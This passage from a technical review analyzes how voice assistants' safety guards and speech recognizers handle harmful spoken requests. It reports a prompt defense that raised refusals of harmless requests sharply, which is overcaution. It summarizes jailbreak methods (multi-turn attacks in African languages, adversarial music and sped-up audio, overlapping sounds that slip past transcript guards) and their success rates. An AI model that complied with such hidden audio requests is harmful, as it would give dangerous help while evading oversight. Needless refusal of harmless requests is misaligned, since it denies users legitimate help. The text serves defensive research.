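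Jailbreaks spread over long conversations also work better in English. Marx and Dunaiski used 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model to a harmful answer. When replayed automatically, these succeeded 72.7% of the time in English, compared with 45.7% in isiXhosa and 49.1% in isiZulu, where the models more often produced gibberish. Native speakers who corrected the wording and adapted to the model's replies raised the rates to 58.0% in isiXhosa and 61.7% in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski credit the better translations, but much of the gain probably came from people adapting as they went, since the success rate in English also rose, to 88.1%, without any translation. A front end that translated these conversations well would pass them to the text model in a language where they succeed more often.

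The closest spoken test of a translation defense used a prompt instead of a separate translator. Ceccatelli and colleagues told the nine audio-language models they tested to restate an unclear request in English and confirm what the user wanted before answering. On average, harmful answers fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 26% to 59%. These refusals increased on every model, and GPT-4o's rose from 11% to 89%.

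Those harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be lower. The prompt also asked the models both to restate the request and to check its intent, and the check may have caused most of the refusals. A separate translator wouldn't need an instruction to check intent. The models also had the recording when they answered, which they wouldn't in a cascade. Gemini 2.5 Pro and SALMONN gave harmful answers more often with the prompt, so asking a model to interpret a request in English doesn't reliably make it more cautious.

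### Checking the transcript in its own language

A developer could skip the translation and have a transcript guard check the request in the original language. This removes one source of error, and the text model can answer users in their own language. Atil and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-4o judged the safety of replies more accurately without first translating them into English.

The guard doesn't necessarily need training examples in every language. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, trained a small text classifier, the part of their system that reads Whisper transcripts, using only English examples. They then tested it in 17 languages and found an improvement in all of them. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe items a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct:

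| Language | F1 before training | F1 after English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| Spanish | 0.523 | 0.689 |
| Arabic | 0.431 | 0.584 |
| Japanese | 0.428 | 0.573 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |
| Average of the 16 other than English | 0.473 | 0.620 |

The improvement shows that some of what the classifier learned carries over between languages. However, English improved more than the other languages, so its lead over their average grew from 0.18 to 0.24. Hindi's score of 0.562 is also too low to rely on. If the classifier's misses and false warnings were equal in number, it would miss about 44% of unsafe requests in Hindi, and about 44% of its warnings would be false.

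The 17 languages don't include Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu or any other African language except Arabic. A classifier can transfer what it learned in English only to a language it already partly understands, so the results for low-resource languages could be much worse. Kang and colleagues also machine-translated the non-English test material from English, and this may be easier for a classifier than the way people speak.

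Other guards use training data in more languages. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups of similar ones and trains on 13 high-resource languages chosen from those groups. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers 46 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali, Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu. It translates each harmful example together with a similar harmless one so that the guard learns to distinguish them in every language. Translating at the training stage, instead of during the live conversation, gives people time to check the translations. The guard still depends on the recognizer, and a badly transcribed Hausa request may not resemble anything in the training data.

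A cautious system could check both the original transcript and an English translation, and block the request if either looks harmful. This would catch more attacks than either check alone, but it would also block more harmless requests. If each check independently blocked 10% of harmless requests, together they would block 19%.

### The cost to people who speak these languages

An English speaker using the same assistant would need neither translation and would have the most accurate recognizer and guard. A Hausa speaker would get more transcription and translation errors, and probably more false refusals, in return for protection against requests that few Hausa speakers make.

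People who speak English with some accents may face a milder version of the problem. In Roh and colleagues' recordings with an echo, Whisper got 25.9% of words wrong for the Kenyan voice and 9.5% to 11.8% for the five other natural accents. When they made the Kenyan voice sound whispered, the error rate reached 346%, mostly because Whisper added words that nobody spoke. Both Kenyan figures come from one synthetic voice, so they may not hold for Kenyan speakers in general. In Savoldi and colleagues' test with real speakers, accent had the strongest effect on GPT-realtime-2, which gave more off-topic replies to non-native English speakers.

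Translation also makes the assistant slower, and even an extra second is noticeable in a spoken conversation. AudioGuard took an average of 1.4 seconds per recording to transcribe speech, check the text and analyze the sound, without translating anything. A front end would add a translation in each direction, and the translator often has to wait for the end of a sentence before it can start.

Developers could limit these problems by deciding for each language whether to translate. If the text model refuses harmful requests in Spanish almost as reliably as in English, translating Spanish adds errors for little benefit. If it refuses them far less often in Telugu and the recognizer is accurate, translation may be worthwhile. Developers would also need to measure how often harmless requests are refused, using recordings of native speakers. In a language that the recognizer mostly gets wrong,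 neither translation nor a guard can help much, because both rely on the transcript. A text box would avoid the recognition errors, but it wouldn't help people who use voice because they can't comfortably read or write the language.

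## Recognition errors that change a safety judgment

Even in English, where speech recognizers do well, a nearly perfect transcript can lead to the wrong decision. Word error rate counts every word equally, but a safety judgment may depend on one or two of them. These invented examples show the difference:

| What the speaker said | What the recognizer wrote | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get rid of the ants in my kitchen? | How do I get rid of the aunts in my kitchen? | 9% |
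| I don't want to hurt my brother. | I want to hurt my brother. | 14% |
| How do I open my neighbor's front door without the key? | How do I open my new front door without the key? | 9% |
| Well, um, so I was just, like, wondering, you know, how do I open my neighbor's front door without the key? | How do I open my neighbor's front door without the key? | 48% |

The mistakes with "ants" and "don't" make an honest speaker look dangerous. Writing "new" for "neighbor's" makes a possible burglar look like someone locked out of their own home. The transcript that omits the ten filler words has by far the highest error rate, but it's the only one that doesn't change the safety judgment.

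When a transcription error hides a harmful request, the attacker benefits only if the answer still helps with the original request. If a request about opening a neighbor's front door is transcribed as one about "my new front door", the advice would still work on the neighbor's door. If someone asks how to get rid of their aunts and the recognizer writes "ants", they would get advice about ant bait, which wouldn't help with the original request.

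### How often a judgment might flip

Suppose the judgment depends on two words in each request, and the recognizer gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^2 = 9.75\%.$$

Many of these errors would still leave the meaning clear. If we assume that one in five reverses the safety judgment, the judgment flips in 0.0975 × 0.20, or 1.95%, of requests. That is much lower than the 46% of transcripts that contained at least one mistake in the first section's calculation, which used the same 5% error rate for a 12-word request.

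An attacker can repeat the request, though. If the recognition errors vary from one recording to the next, someone who says the same request 20 times has about a 33% chance that an error will change the safety judgment at least once.

Most flips would affect honest users because there are more of them. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. A flip rate of 1.95% in both directions would make about 20 harmful requests look harmless and about 19,500 harmless ones look harmful. The second number is too high, since random mistakes rarely turn an ordinary sentence into a dangerous one. But even if harmless requests flipped a hundred times less often, about 195 would still be misjudged, roughly ten times the number of misjudged harmful requests.

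### The same judge on correct and recognized transcripts

*LALM-as-a-Judge* measured how recognition errors affect automated safety judges. Its dialogues each contain one unsafe turn, read by a synthetic voice, and a judge scores each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Sensitivity is how far the average score falls when a safe dialogue gains an unsafe turn, measured at whichever of five severity levels shows the smallest fall. A negative value means that the judge rated the unsafe versions as safer. The larger Whisper model got 1.95% of words wrong in the unsafe turns and the smaller one 5.27%. These are the sensitivities of four judges that read only text:

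| Judge | Correct transcript | Larger Whisper model | Smaller Whisper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.457 | 0.282 | 0.288 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.015 | −0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −0.127 | 0.226 | 0.213 |

Llama lost 38% of its sensitivity when it read the larger Whisper model's transcripts, although fewer than one word in 50 was wrong. According to the paper, this happens because a judgment depends on a few words, so a small error can remove the evidence.

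Recognition errors are probably only part of the explanation. If the unsafe turns averaged 20 words, an error rate of 1.95% would put errors in at most 39% of them. To produce a 38% drop, nearly every error would have to completely remove the judge's reaction to the turn. The smaller Whisper model made more than twice as many errors but didn't reduce Llama's sensitivity any further. MiniCPM even improved, although recognition errors shouldn't add evidence of harm. Other differences between the transcripts, such as punctuation, may also have affected the judges. The researchers chose the judge's prompt separately for each type of transcript, so different prompts could account for some of the difference.

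These figures show that a developer can't predict a judge's behavior from the recognizer's error rate and has to test the judge and recognizer together. Because sensitivity is an average score, the figures don't measure how many dialogues a guard would have wrongly let through.

Self-harm was one of the topics with the most recognition errors. The larger Whisper model got 2.83% of words wrong in turns about self-harm and 1.55% in turns about violence. For the smaller model, the figures were 7.25% and 4.13%. An error in a turn about self-harm could hide that someone needs help. Real speakers in distress may also be harder to transcribe than a synthetic voice.

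Transcription errors had a smaller effect in a study of toxic speech. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, checked the automatic transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish recordings and corrected the 21% that were inaccurate. They ran three text-based toxicity classifiers on both versions. The corrections improved overall accuracy slightly but hardly changed how often the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless recordings that mentioned groups such as women or Muslims. Bell and colleagues conclude that the classifiers cause this bias and that better transcription is unlikely to reduce it.

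The two results are compatible. Toxic speech often contains several offensive words, so a classifier may still detect it after the speech recognizer misses one. But a dangerous request may depend on a single noun. Correcting transcripts also couldn't help with the 79% of recordings whose transcripts were already right.

Recognizers can also add offensive words. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) found that nearly one in ten children's videos on YouTube had at least one highly inappropriate word in a transcript from Amazon's or Google's recognizer. Two people listened to the recordings and confirmed that nobody had said those words. Those recognizers are now old, but a guard that read such a transcript could block a child's harmless question.

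None of these experiments measured whether a text model would refuse a request, and some safety tests leave out speech recognition. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models authorize the right voice commands in a vehicle, assumes accurate transcription and leaves recognition errors to future work.

### Spoken and typed requests on FunAudioLLM

In Chen and colleagues' tests of written jailbreaks, the cascade FunAudioLLM gave harmful answers to 10% of the 50 plain requests when they were typed and 24% when they were spoken. The researchers suggest that noise from the speech synthesizer and the recognizer weakened the text model's safeguards. If so, transcription made this system less safe when handling plain spoken requests.

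The difference is 12 requests against 5, each with ten tries. If the typed and spoken results came from separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. Both forms used the same requests, which makes the comparison stronger, but the published totals don't show which requests had different results.

The results for the other models in the experiment give mixed support. For Mini-Omni, which doesn't transcribe, the success rate rose from 2% with typed prompts to 18% with spoken ones, a slightly larger increase than the cascade's. The rate rose from 2% to 4% for Qwen2-Audio and fell from 40% to 16% for SpeechGPT. Speech can therefore raise the success rate without any recognition errors. For models that take in audio directly, Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that developers did safety training on text but not on audio. This can't explain the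 cascade's result, because its text model receives only text.

Recognition noise remains a plausible explanation for FunAudioLLM's results, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. Chen and colleagues don't report transcripts or word error rates for the plain requests. Typing the recognizer's transcripts into the same text model would test this directly. If about 24% of the transcripts got harmful answers, their wording would be responsible, but if only 10% did, the cause would be something else, perhaps different instructions or settings for spoken requests.

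The effect may also be small on each try. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the FunAudioLLM totals would correspond to about 1% per try for typed requests and 2.7% for spoken ones. In *VoiceBench*, the cascade of Whisper and LLaMA-3.1-8B failed to refuse 10 of 520 spoken requests, with one try each. Recognition errors caused at most those ten failures, or 1.9% of the requests, which is close to the difference between FunAudioLLM's typed and spoken rates. Errors this rare would matter mainly when an attacker can try repeatedly.

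### Short commands in loud babble

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared a cascade of Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in speech directly. The task, which included no harmful requests, was to turn a spoken command into a structured instruction, such as an action and the device it applies to. Both systems learned the task from text alone.

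One test added background voices to recordings from SLURP, a set of requests to a home assistant. The speech had about three times the power of the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels). The direct model identified the user's intent 59.47% of the time and the cascade 50.69%. When both received correct written text instead, they scored almost the same (91.57% and 91.21%), so nearly all of the gap came from how they processed the sound.

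The paper's examples come from smaller versions of the cascade (Whisper and Qwen2.5-3B) and the direct model (Qwen2.5-Omni-3B). When Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", the smaller cascade tried to deactivate the feet. When Whisper transcribed a question about rain as "Is it going straight on Monday?", the cascade treated it as a question about transport. The smaller direct model interpreted both requests correctly, but it chose rock when someone asked for rap music. The cascade avoided that mistake, and Whisper had transcribed the request correctly.

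Errors like mistaking rap for rock could matter for safety, because a system can get the general intent right but the detail that determines the risk wrong. The direct models' advantage was less consistent on such details. At the same noise level, the larger direct model scored 42.3 on identifying names, dates and similar items, compared with 39.6 for its cascade, while the smaller one scored 38.8, compared with 39.0 for its cascade.

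The result doesn't show which system would refuse more harmful requests. A model can often infer "heat" instead of "feet" in a home assistant because only "heat" fits its limited set of actions, but an open-ended assistant has no such limit. A model that understands a harmful request better in a noisy room may also be more able to answer it, so better understanding improves safety only if the model then refuses. The babble also wasn't optimized to cause a particular mistake.

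### Text written over silence

Whisper can also write sentences when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper-large-v3 on recordings without speech. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. The rate was lower in an earlier study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), where the same model produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. Different recordings and settings could explain the gap.

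Whisper's decoder works like a language model conditioned on the encoder's output. When the audio provides little information, the decoder produces text that was common in its training data. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that this text usually comes from a limited set of phrases. Many of them, such as "thank you for watching", were apparently learned from video subtitles.

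A phrase like that rarely changes a safety judgment. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Whisper's transcripts of their optimized music had toxicity scores close to 0, even though many contained invented text.

Errors are more serious when the transcript adds invented text to real speech. Zolkepli describes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who transcribed more than 13,000 recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38%, or about 50 transcripts, were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence or made false associations. A guard might block someone because of an invented sentence, or a text model might respond to it as part of the request.

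A separate speech detector can remove some silent recordings before they reach the recognizer, and a filter can delete known invented phrases, such as "thank you for watching", from the transcript. Deleting that phrase does little harm in most requests. But the filter can't catch a newly invented sentence about violence, and the speech detector won't necessarily remove pauses within a person's speech.

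Developers can also retrain the recognizer to write nothing when there is no speech, but this can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper fine-tuned for Malay, with non-speech audio in its training data, wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's room-noise clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for an original Whisper model. It also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase, so if a speaker repeats "no" for emphasis, the transcript could omit the most important part of the message.

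Zolkepli got better results by training on silent recordings and recordings in which a voice really says the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the recordings in a harder, real-world set without voices.

### Who gets more of the errors

Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. In the study of YouTube videos, the likely causes of false taboo words included the speech of children and of people who spoke English as a second language. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which recognizers' accuracy varied with the speaker's gender or accent.

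The chance of a wrong judgment rises almost in proportion to the error rate. In the earlier illustration, the recognizer gets each of a request's two decisive words wrong 5% of the time, and 1.95% of the speaker's requests are misjudged. If it gets each word wrong 25% of the time, at least one of the two is wrong in 43.75% of requests. With the same one-in-five chance that this reverses the judgment, 8.75% of requests are misjudged. Whisper's error rate reached 25% for the synthetic Kenyan voice in Roh and colleagues' recordings with an echo.

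The average over all users can hide this difference. If 5% of speakers have the higher rate and everyone else has the lower one, about 2.3% of all requests are misjudged. A developer who tracks only that figure would miss that one group's rate is more than four times everyone else's. Testing harmless requests separately for each group of speakers would reveal the difference.

### Catching an error before the answer

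Besides training the guard on imperfect transcripts, a developer can try to detect unreliable transcripts. The recognizer could, for example, produce several candidate transcripts. For the kitchen question, the candidates might include "ants" and "aunts", and a text model could use the word "kitchen" to decide that the speaker probably meant insects.

A guard that blocks a request if any candidate transcript looks harmful would catch more errors that hide harm, but it would also block more harmless requests. If each of five candidates for a harmless request had a 1% chance of looking harmful, independently, the guard would block 4.9% of harmless requests. Checking several candidates also helps only if one of them contains the right word. If the recognizer gave "new front door" a very high probability, all five might include it and differ only in punctuation.

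Confidence scores are another option, but asking a model to predict whether it will transcribe correctly works poorly. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, prompted Qwen2-Audio to predict whether its transcription of a noisy recording would be reliable. It often predicted a reliable transcription for recordings it then transcribed badly.

They then trained a small classifier on the output of the model's audio encoder to predict the transcript's word error rate before the model had written any text. The classifier chose between four classes: no errors, up to 10%, 10% to 30%, and above 30%. The table compares the classifier with other signals using macro-F1, the average F1 over the four classes, given as a percentage.

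| What the prediction used | Test recordings from the same sources as training | Recordings from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| The exact level of the added noise | 57.9% | 51.6% |
| The average probability of the words the model wrote | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| A separate model that compares the recording with the finished transcript | 70.8% | 64.7% |
| The output of the audio encoder | 81.1% | 78.1% |

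This clearly improves on ordinary confidence scores and adds almost no computation. A cascade could probably use the same method, since Whisper also has an encoder, but Javadi and colleagues tested only audio-language models.

The main weakness of these classes for safety is that they depend on word error rate. Even a perfect predictor would put "aunts" and "my new front door" in the class with up to 10% of words wrong, and the transcript that dropped ten filler words in the worst class. A system that asked for clarification only when it expected more than 10% of words to be wrong would interrupt the rambling speaker and miss both dangerous mistakes. A better predictor would learn which errors change a guard's decision. Developers could create the training data by running the guard on correct and recognized transcripts of the same recordings.

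The training data also left out some of the people who need the predictor most. Before adding noise, Javadi and colleagues removed any recording on which the model got 5% or more of the words wrong. The predictor was therefore trained mainly on errors caused by noise and echo, and it may not detect errors caused by an accent or a speech impairment. They also didn't test it on noise optimized by an attacker.

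*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) recommends that a voice agent check doubtful details with the user before acting, for example by asking "fifteen or fifty?" before it places an order. Asking about one word is quicker than asking the user to repeat everything, and it shows the user what the agent is unsure about. In the paper's tests, a separate decision step cut the share of overheard conversation that an agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%, but the tests don't show how often clarifying questions correct misheard words.

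Asking for clarification helps honest users more than it hinders attackers. Someone asking about ants in the kitchen will correct a transcript that says "aunts", but someone trying to enter a neighbor's house can lie and say the door is their own. Asking an attacker to repeat a request also gives them another try. The system should therefore run the safety check again on the clarified request together with the earlier transcript, and limit how many times the user can repeat it.

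Repeating the same words may produce the same error for a speaker whom the recognizer often misunderstands. Moving away from a noisy road can help, but it doesn't fix errors caused by an accent or speech impairment. Showing the transcript on a screen would let many of these users correct the wrong word by typing, and those who can't type could choose between two spoken options.

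## A guard that reads the transcript while the model hears the audio

In a cascade, the safety check and the text model work from the same words, even when the recognizer gets some of them wrong. But a cascade can't respond to tone of voice, so many developers give the recording to an audio-language model and use a transcript guard to decide whether the model may answer. AudioGuard, whose text classifier Kang and colleagues tested in 17 languages, is a detailed example of this design, though it also checks for some things that a transcript leaves out.

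### How AudioGuard works

AudioGuard processes each recording in two parts that run at the same time. In the first, Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the recording, and TextGuard, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, scores the transcript for 15 kinds of harmful content, such as fraud or self-harm. In the second, SoundGuard checks the waveform directly for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire or screams.

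A list of rules then combines the scores. Each rule applies only when every score it mentions reaches a threshold. A rule against faked statements by politicians, for example, could be

$$s_{\text{politician's voice}} \ge 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad c_{\text{misinformation}} \ge 0.5,$$

where s is a score from SoundGuard and c is one from TextGuard. A politician's voice alone would not trigger it. Developers can change the rules for each product without retraining either classifier, but extreme thresholds work badly. On Kang and colleagues' own test sets, AudioGuard's accuracy was 86.6% with all thresholds at 0.5 and above 80% at 0.3 and 0.7, but it fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

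### What the accuracy figures measure

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with five audio-language models prompted to act as safety judges. AudioGuard averaged 0.871 accuracy across seven test sets, and Gemini 3 came second with 0.740. For recordings with speech, a judgment counted as correct only if it was right about both the content and the voice or sound. The table separates this combined score from accuracy on the content alone. Kang and colleagues built the first two test sets for this study.

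| Test set | AudioGuard, both right | Gemini 3, both right | TextGuard, content right | Gemini 3, content right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech in particular voices | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Recordings made with ElevenLabs voices | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| Nemotron-Audio | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.723 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.902 |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 0.743 | 0.680 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
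| AdvWave | 0.953 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of AudioGuard's lead comes from identifying voices. In the first row, Gemini 3 judged the content as well as TextGuard did but often failed to identify the speaker. On the last four test sets in the table, AudioGuard's lead in the combined score shrinks to 4 points on average (0.876 against 0.836). The comparison also favors AudioGuard on recordings without speech, because the prompt for the other models covered the speaker and the content but not sounds such as gunfire.

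For jailbreaks, the content columns matter more. AdvWave contains recordings with adversarial perturbations, and both TextGuard and Gemini 3 judged their content correctly every time. AudioGuard's higher combined score on that set therefore doesn't come from recognizing harmful requests better. TextGuard's perfect score suggests that Whisper could still transcribe the requests despite the perturbations, which is consistent with the high toxicity scores that Chen and colleagues found for similar recordings. But if the set contains only attacks, a classifier that flagged everything would also score 1.000.

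Some of the figures for Nemotron-Audio can't be right. As printed, they have both systems getting content and voice both right more often than they got content right, which is impossible on the same recordings. Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard only as a classifier, so they don't report an attack success rate for a model it protects.

### Training on imperfect transcripts

Kang and colleagues passed some of TextGuard's training text through a speech synthesizer and then a recognizer, so that the guard would learn from the kinds of mistakes recognizers make. This raised its average content accuracy on their two speech test sets from 0.917 to 0.948, removing more than a third of its errors. Most of the test recordings were also synthetic, so the gain may be smaller for people whose accents or speech impairments cause different recognition mistakes.

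Kang and colleagues also mixed background noise into the recordings of harmful speech, and AudioGuard's combined score fell from 0.832 to 0.793. They call this a test of overlapping sound, but they used only ten noise recordings and did not add a second person making a request. We can't tell whether the noise mainly affected the transcript or the identification of voices.

### How long the reply has to wait

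AudioGuard took an average of 1.423 seconds per recording, compared with 3.245 seconds for Gemini 3. These times aren't directly comparable, because Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but reached Gemini 3 over the internet, which adds network delay. Two open models, Gemma 3n and Audio Flamingo 3, were faster than AudioGuard, at 0.823 and 1.042 seconds, but much less accurate.

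The transcript can arrive after the model has started to respond, as OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns, so the application has to hold the reply back. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, does this by turning off automatic replies and requesting one only after the transcript passes the check, according to its *Realtime API Guardrails* documentation. If the transcript fails, the user hears a spoken warning instead.

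In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen and colleagues cite normal delays of 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for language models and a guideline that users tolerate waits of about 2 seconds. If the model started only after AudioGuard had finished, the user would wait 1.8 to 2.9 seconds. If the model prepared its reply during the check and the application held the reply until the check finished, the wait would be about 1.5 seconds at most. The application would also have to hold back any actions, since some, such as sending a message, can't be undone. If the check blocks a recording, the application should delete it from the conversation, or the model may receive it again with the next question.

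### When the transcript looks harmless

Even a guard that finishes in time judges the transcript, f(x′), while the model receives the recording, x′. The chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{guard passes } f(x'))\;P(\text{harmful reply to } x' \mid \text{guard passes } f(x')).$$

An attack is likely to succeed when the guard usually passes the transcript and the model usually complies with the audio, as with Chen and colleagues' optimized music. The music's transcripts look harmless, so a guard would pass nearly all of them and the success rate on Qwen2-Audio would stay close to 88%. When the noise instead covered a harmful request read aloud, the attack worked in 83.6% of tries without a guard, but a guard that caught 95% of those requests would cut that to about 4%.

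SoundGuard probably wouldn't help with the music, because Kang and colleagues trained it to recognize particular voices and events, not adversarial noise. A cascade avoids the problem because its text model never receives the music.

A garbled transcript can also hide an attack. Chen and colleagues sped up some of their recordings until people struggled to follow them. In one test, the transcripts' toxicity score fell from 0.35 at double speed to 0.02 at triple speed, where the attack still worked on every try. A guard could refuse recordings whose transcripts seem unreliable, but it would then refuse many people whose speech the recognizer regularly mistranscribes. It would also miss attacks hidden in clear, harmless speech.

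The guard's transcript can differ from what the model hears even without an attack. In an example from OpenAI, the recognizer wrote "I had otoo accident" while the audio model correctly recognized "auto accident". If the recognizer misheard a harmful word, the guard could miss it and the model could still act on it. OpenAI's remedy is to have the audio model write the transcript. This costs 3 to 5 times as much as a separate recognizer if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation.

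If the model transcribes the audio itself, the guard's transcript should ordinarily disagree less with what the model hears, but the guard then depends on the model it is supposed to protect. A recording that can manipulate the model's answer may also be able to manipulate its transcript. A separate recognizer makes more mistakes that the model doesn't share, but an attacker would have to fool both the recognizer and the model.

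### Checking the reply as well

A guard can read a harmful reply as text even if the request was hidden in music. Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta that reads the request and reply together. The table shows how often it flagged successful and failed attacks on Qwen2-Audio.

| What the noise was added to | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged |
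|---|---|---|
| The harmful request, read aloud | 99.9% | 75.6% |
| The same request, sped up | 99.5% | 85.1% |
| Harmless speech | 100% | 100% |
| Sound effects | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Music | 94.3% | 72.9% |

If Llama-Guard-3 performed this well in a real product, it would cut the music attack's success rate from 88.2% to about 5%. But it also flagged most of the failed attacks, and with harmless speech it flagged everything, so the test hardly shows whether it can tell a harmful reply from a harmless one. Chen and colleagues found that some of the failed attacks it flagged had replies that only repeated the harmful request. The test also contained no ordinary questions, so the last column is not a benign refusal rate.

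Llama-Guard-3 detected 0% of the attacks that play a sound after an innocent user's question to make the model reply with a fixed, rude refusal. Since that refusal contains no dangerous information, this shows that Llama-Guard-3 doesn't detect when someone other than the user controls the reply, but it doesn't show that Llama-Guard-3 would miss instructions for making a weapon.

It might be more useful here to check whether the reply fits the transcribed question. For example, a rude refusal would not fit a question about planets, and neither would harmful instructions fit a question about the weather. A mismatch would be a warning sign that the guard and the model had processed different requests. The check would need to allow for good replies that respond to the voice, such as asking a crying user whether they are all right. Like any check on the reply, it would also have to wait until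 the model had written enough to judge.

### Recordings with more than one sound

The transcript can also look harmless because the recording contains several sounds and the recognizer transcribes only some of them. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on compositional attacks, built SACRED-Bench to test this without optimized noise. They paired each recording with a typed question that looks harmless on its own. For recordings with either of two kinds of overlapping sound, the question is something like whether the audio is suitable for a young child, and the attack succeeds if the model approves the audio. For recordings of dialogues, the question is about something the speakers discussed, and the attack succeeds unless the model refuses.

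| What the recording contains | Recordings | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success against SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech that partly overlaps harmless speech | 400 | 37.25% | 12.93% |
| Harmless speech over harmful sounds | 1,364 | 88.56% | 5.16% |
| Two people discussing something harmful | 717 | 63.93% | 14.08% |

The paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate as 65.41% in its text and 66.75% in its main table, but weighting the three rates by the number of recordings gives 73.2%. For SALMONN-Guard, the defense that Yang and colleagues propose, the same calculation gives 9.0%, while the table gives 11.32% and the abstract gives about 20%. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference also gives 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20% for SALMONN-Guard.

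Only the dialogue test measures jailbreaks in the usual sense, but the paper counts confused replies as successes there. Excluding those replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 55.12% of the questions about dialogues. In the other two tests, the model fails to detect harmful audio but doesn't provide harmful information.

Those two tests also didn't include the harmful speech or sounds played alone, so they don't show how much the mixing matters. Qwen2-Audio had a 100% attack success rate in both tests and false alarms on 1.25% of harmless recordings. A model that approved every recording would have nearly the same results, so Qwen2-Audio may have approved the audio without being misled by the mixture.

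### What a single transcript keeps

Yang and colleagues didn't test transcripts of these recordings, but we can predict what would happen to each kind.

When speakers overlap, the recognizer may transcribe both or only the louder one. Two listeners detected the harmful speech in 98% of a small sample, so a good recognizer might transcribe enough of it for the guard to read the request. If the recognizer transcribes only the harmless speech, the guard passes the recording, and an audio-language model may still respond to the harmful speech. A cascade would be safer in that case because its text model would never receive the harmful words.

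A transcript of a dialogue should keep nearly all of the harmful content, since it is in the words. The transcript may not show who said what, but this rarely makes a harmful plan look harmless. But the guard must read the transcript and the typed question together. In one of the paper's examples, the speakers discuss faking reviews for an online shop, and the typed question asks only how to improve ratings "as mentioned in the conversation". Transcription doesn't remove this attack, so a cascade would still depend on its text model to refuse.

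When harmless speech plays over harmful sounds, an ordinary transcript keeps only the speech. The sounds came from online videos with sexual, violent or criminal content. If a parent asked whether the recording was suitable for a child, a text model that read the transcript would probably answer yes. A cascade would do no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and perhaps worse, because it discards the only evidence of the problem. SoundGuard is designed for this kind of recording.

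### A guard that listens

SALMONN-Guard processes the recording and the typed question together, without making a transcript. Yang and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 10,000 examples, most of them harmful mixtures of the same three kinds as in the test. The guard either refuses a request or passes it to the answering model.

It did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three kinds of recording. On the dialogues, it gave harmful answers to only 2.15% of the questions, and most of its other failures were confused replies. It also raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, though with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The rate could be higher for harmless recordings that sound alarming, such as a scene from a war film.

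SALMONN-Guard's training partly carried over to attacks that were not in its training data. Requests with a harmful word spelled aloud succeeded 23.17% of the time against Qwen2.5-Omni and 0% against SALMONN-Guard. For a set of edited recordings, the rates were 33% and 3%. These figures don't show how many harmless recordings of the same kinds SALMONN-Guard would have blocked.

The main weakness of an audio guard is that attackers can optimize noise against it too. Kim and colleagues used harmless-sounding recordings to make Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model from which SALMONN-Guard was fine-tuned, give harmful answers in 85.5% of their tests. Noise made for the original model might not work on the fine-tuned version, but Yang and colleagues have published SALMONN-Guard, so an attacker can study it directly. A transcript guard never receives the noise, but it depends on a speech recognizer that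 an attacker can disrupt. The two kinds of guard fail in different ways, so using both should catch more attacks, but it would also block more harmless requests.

### When to withhold the recording

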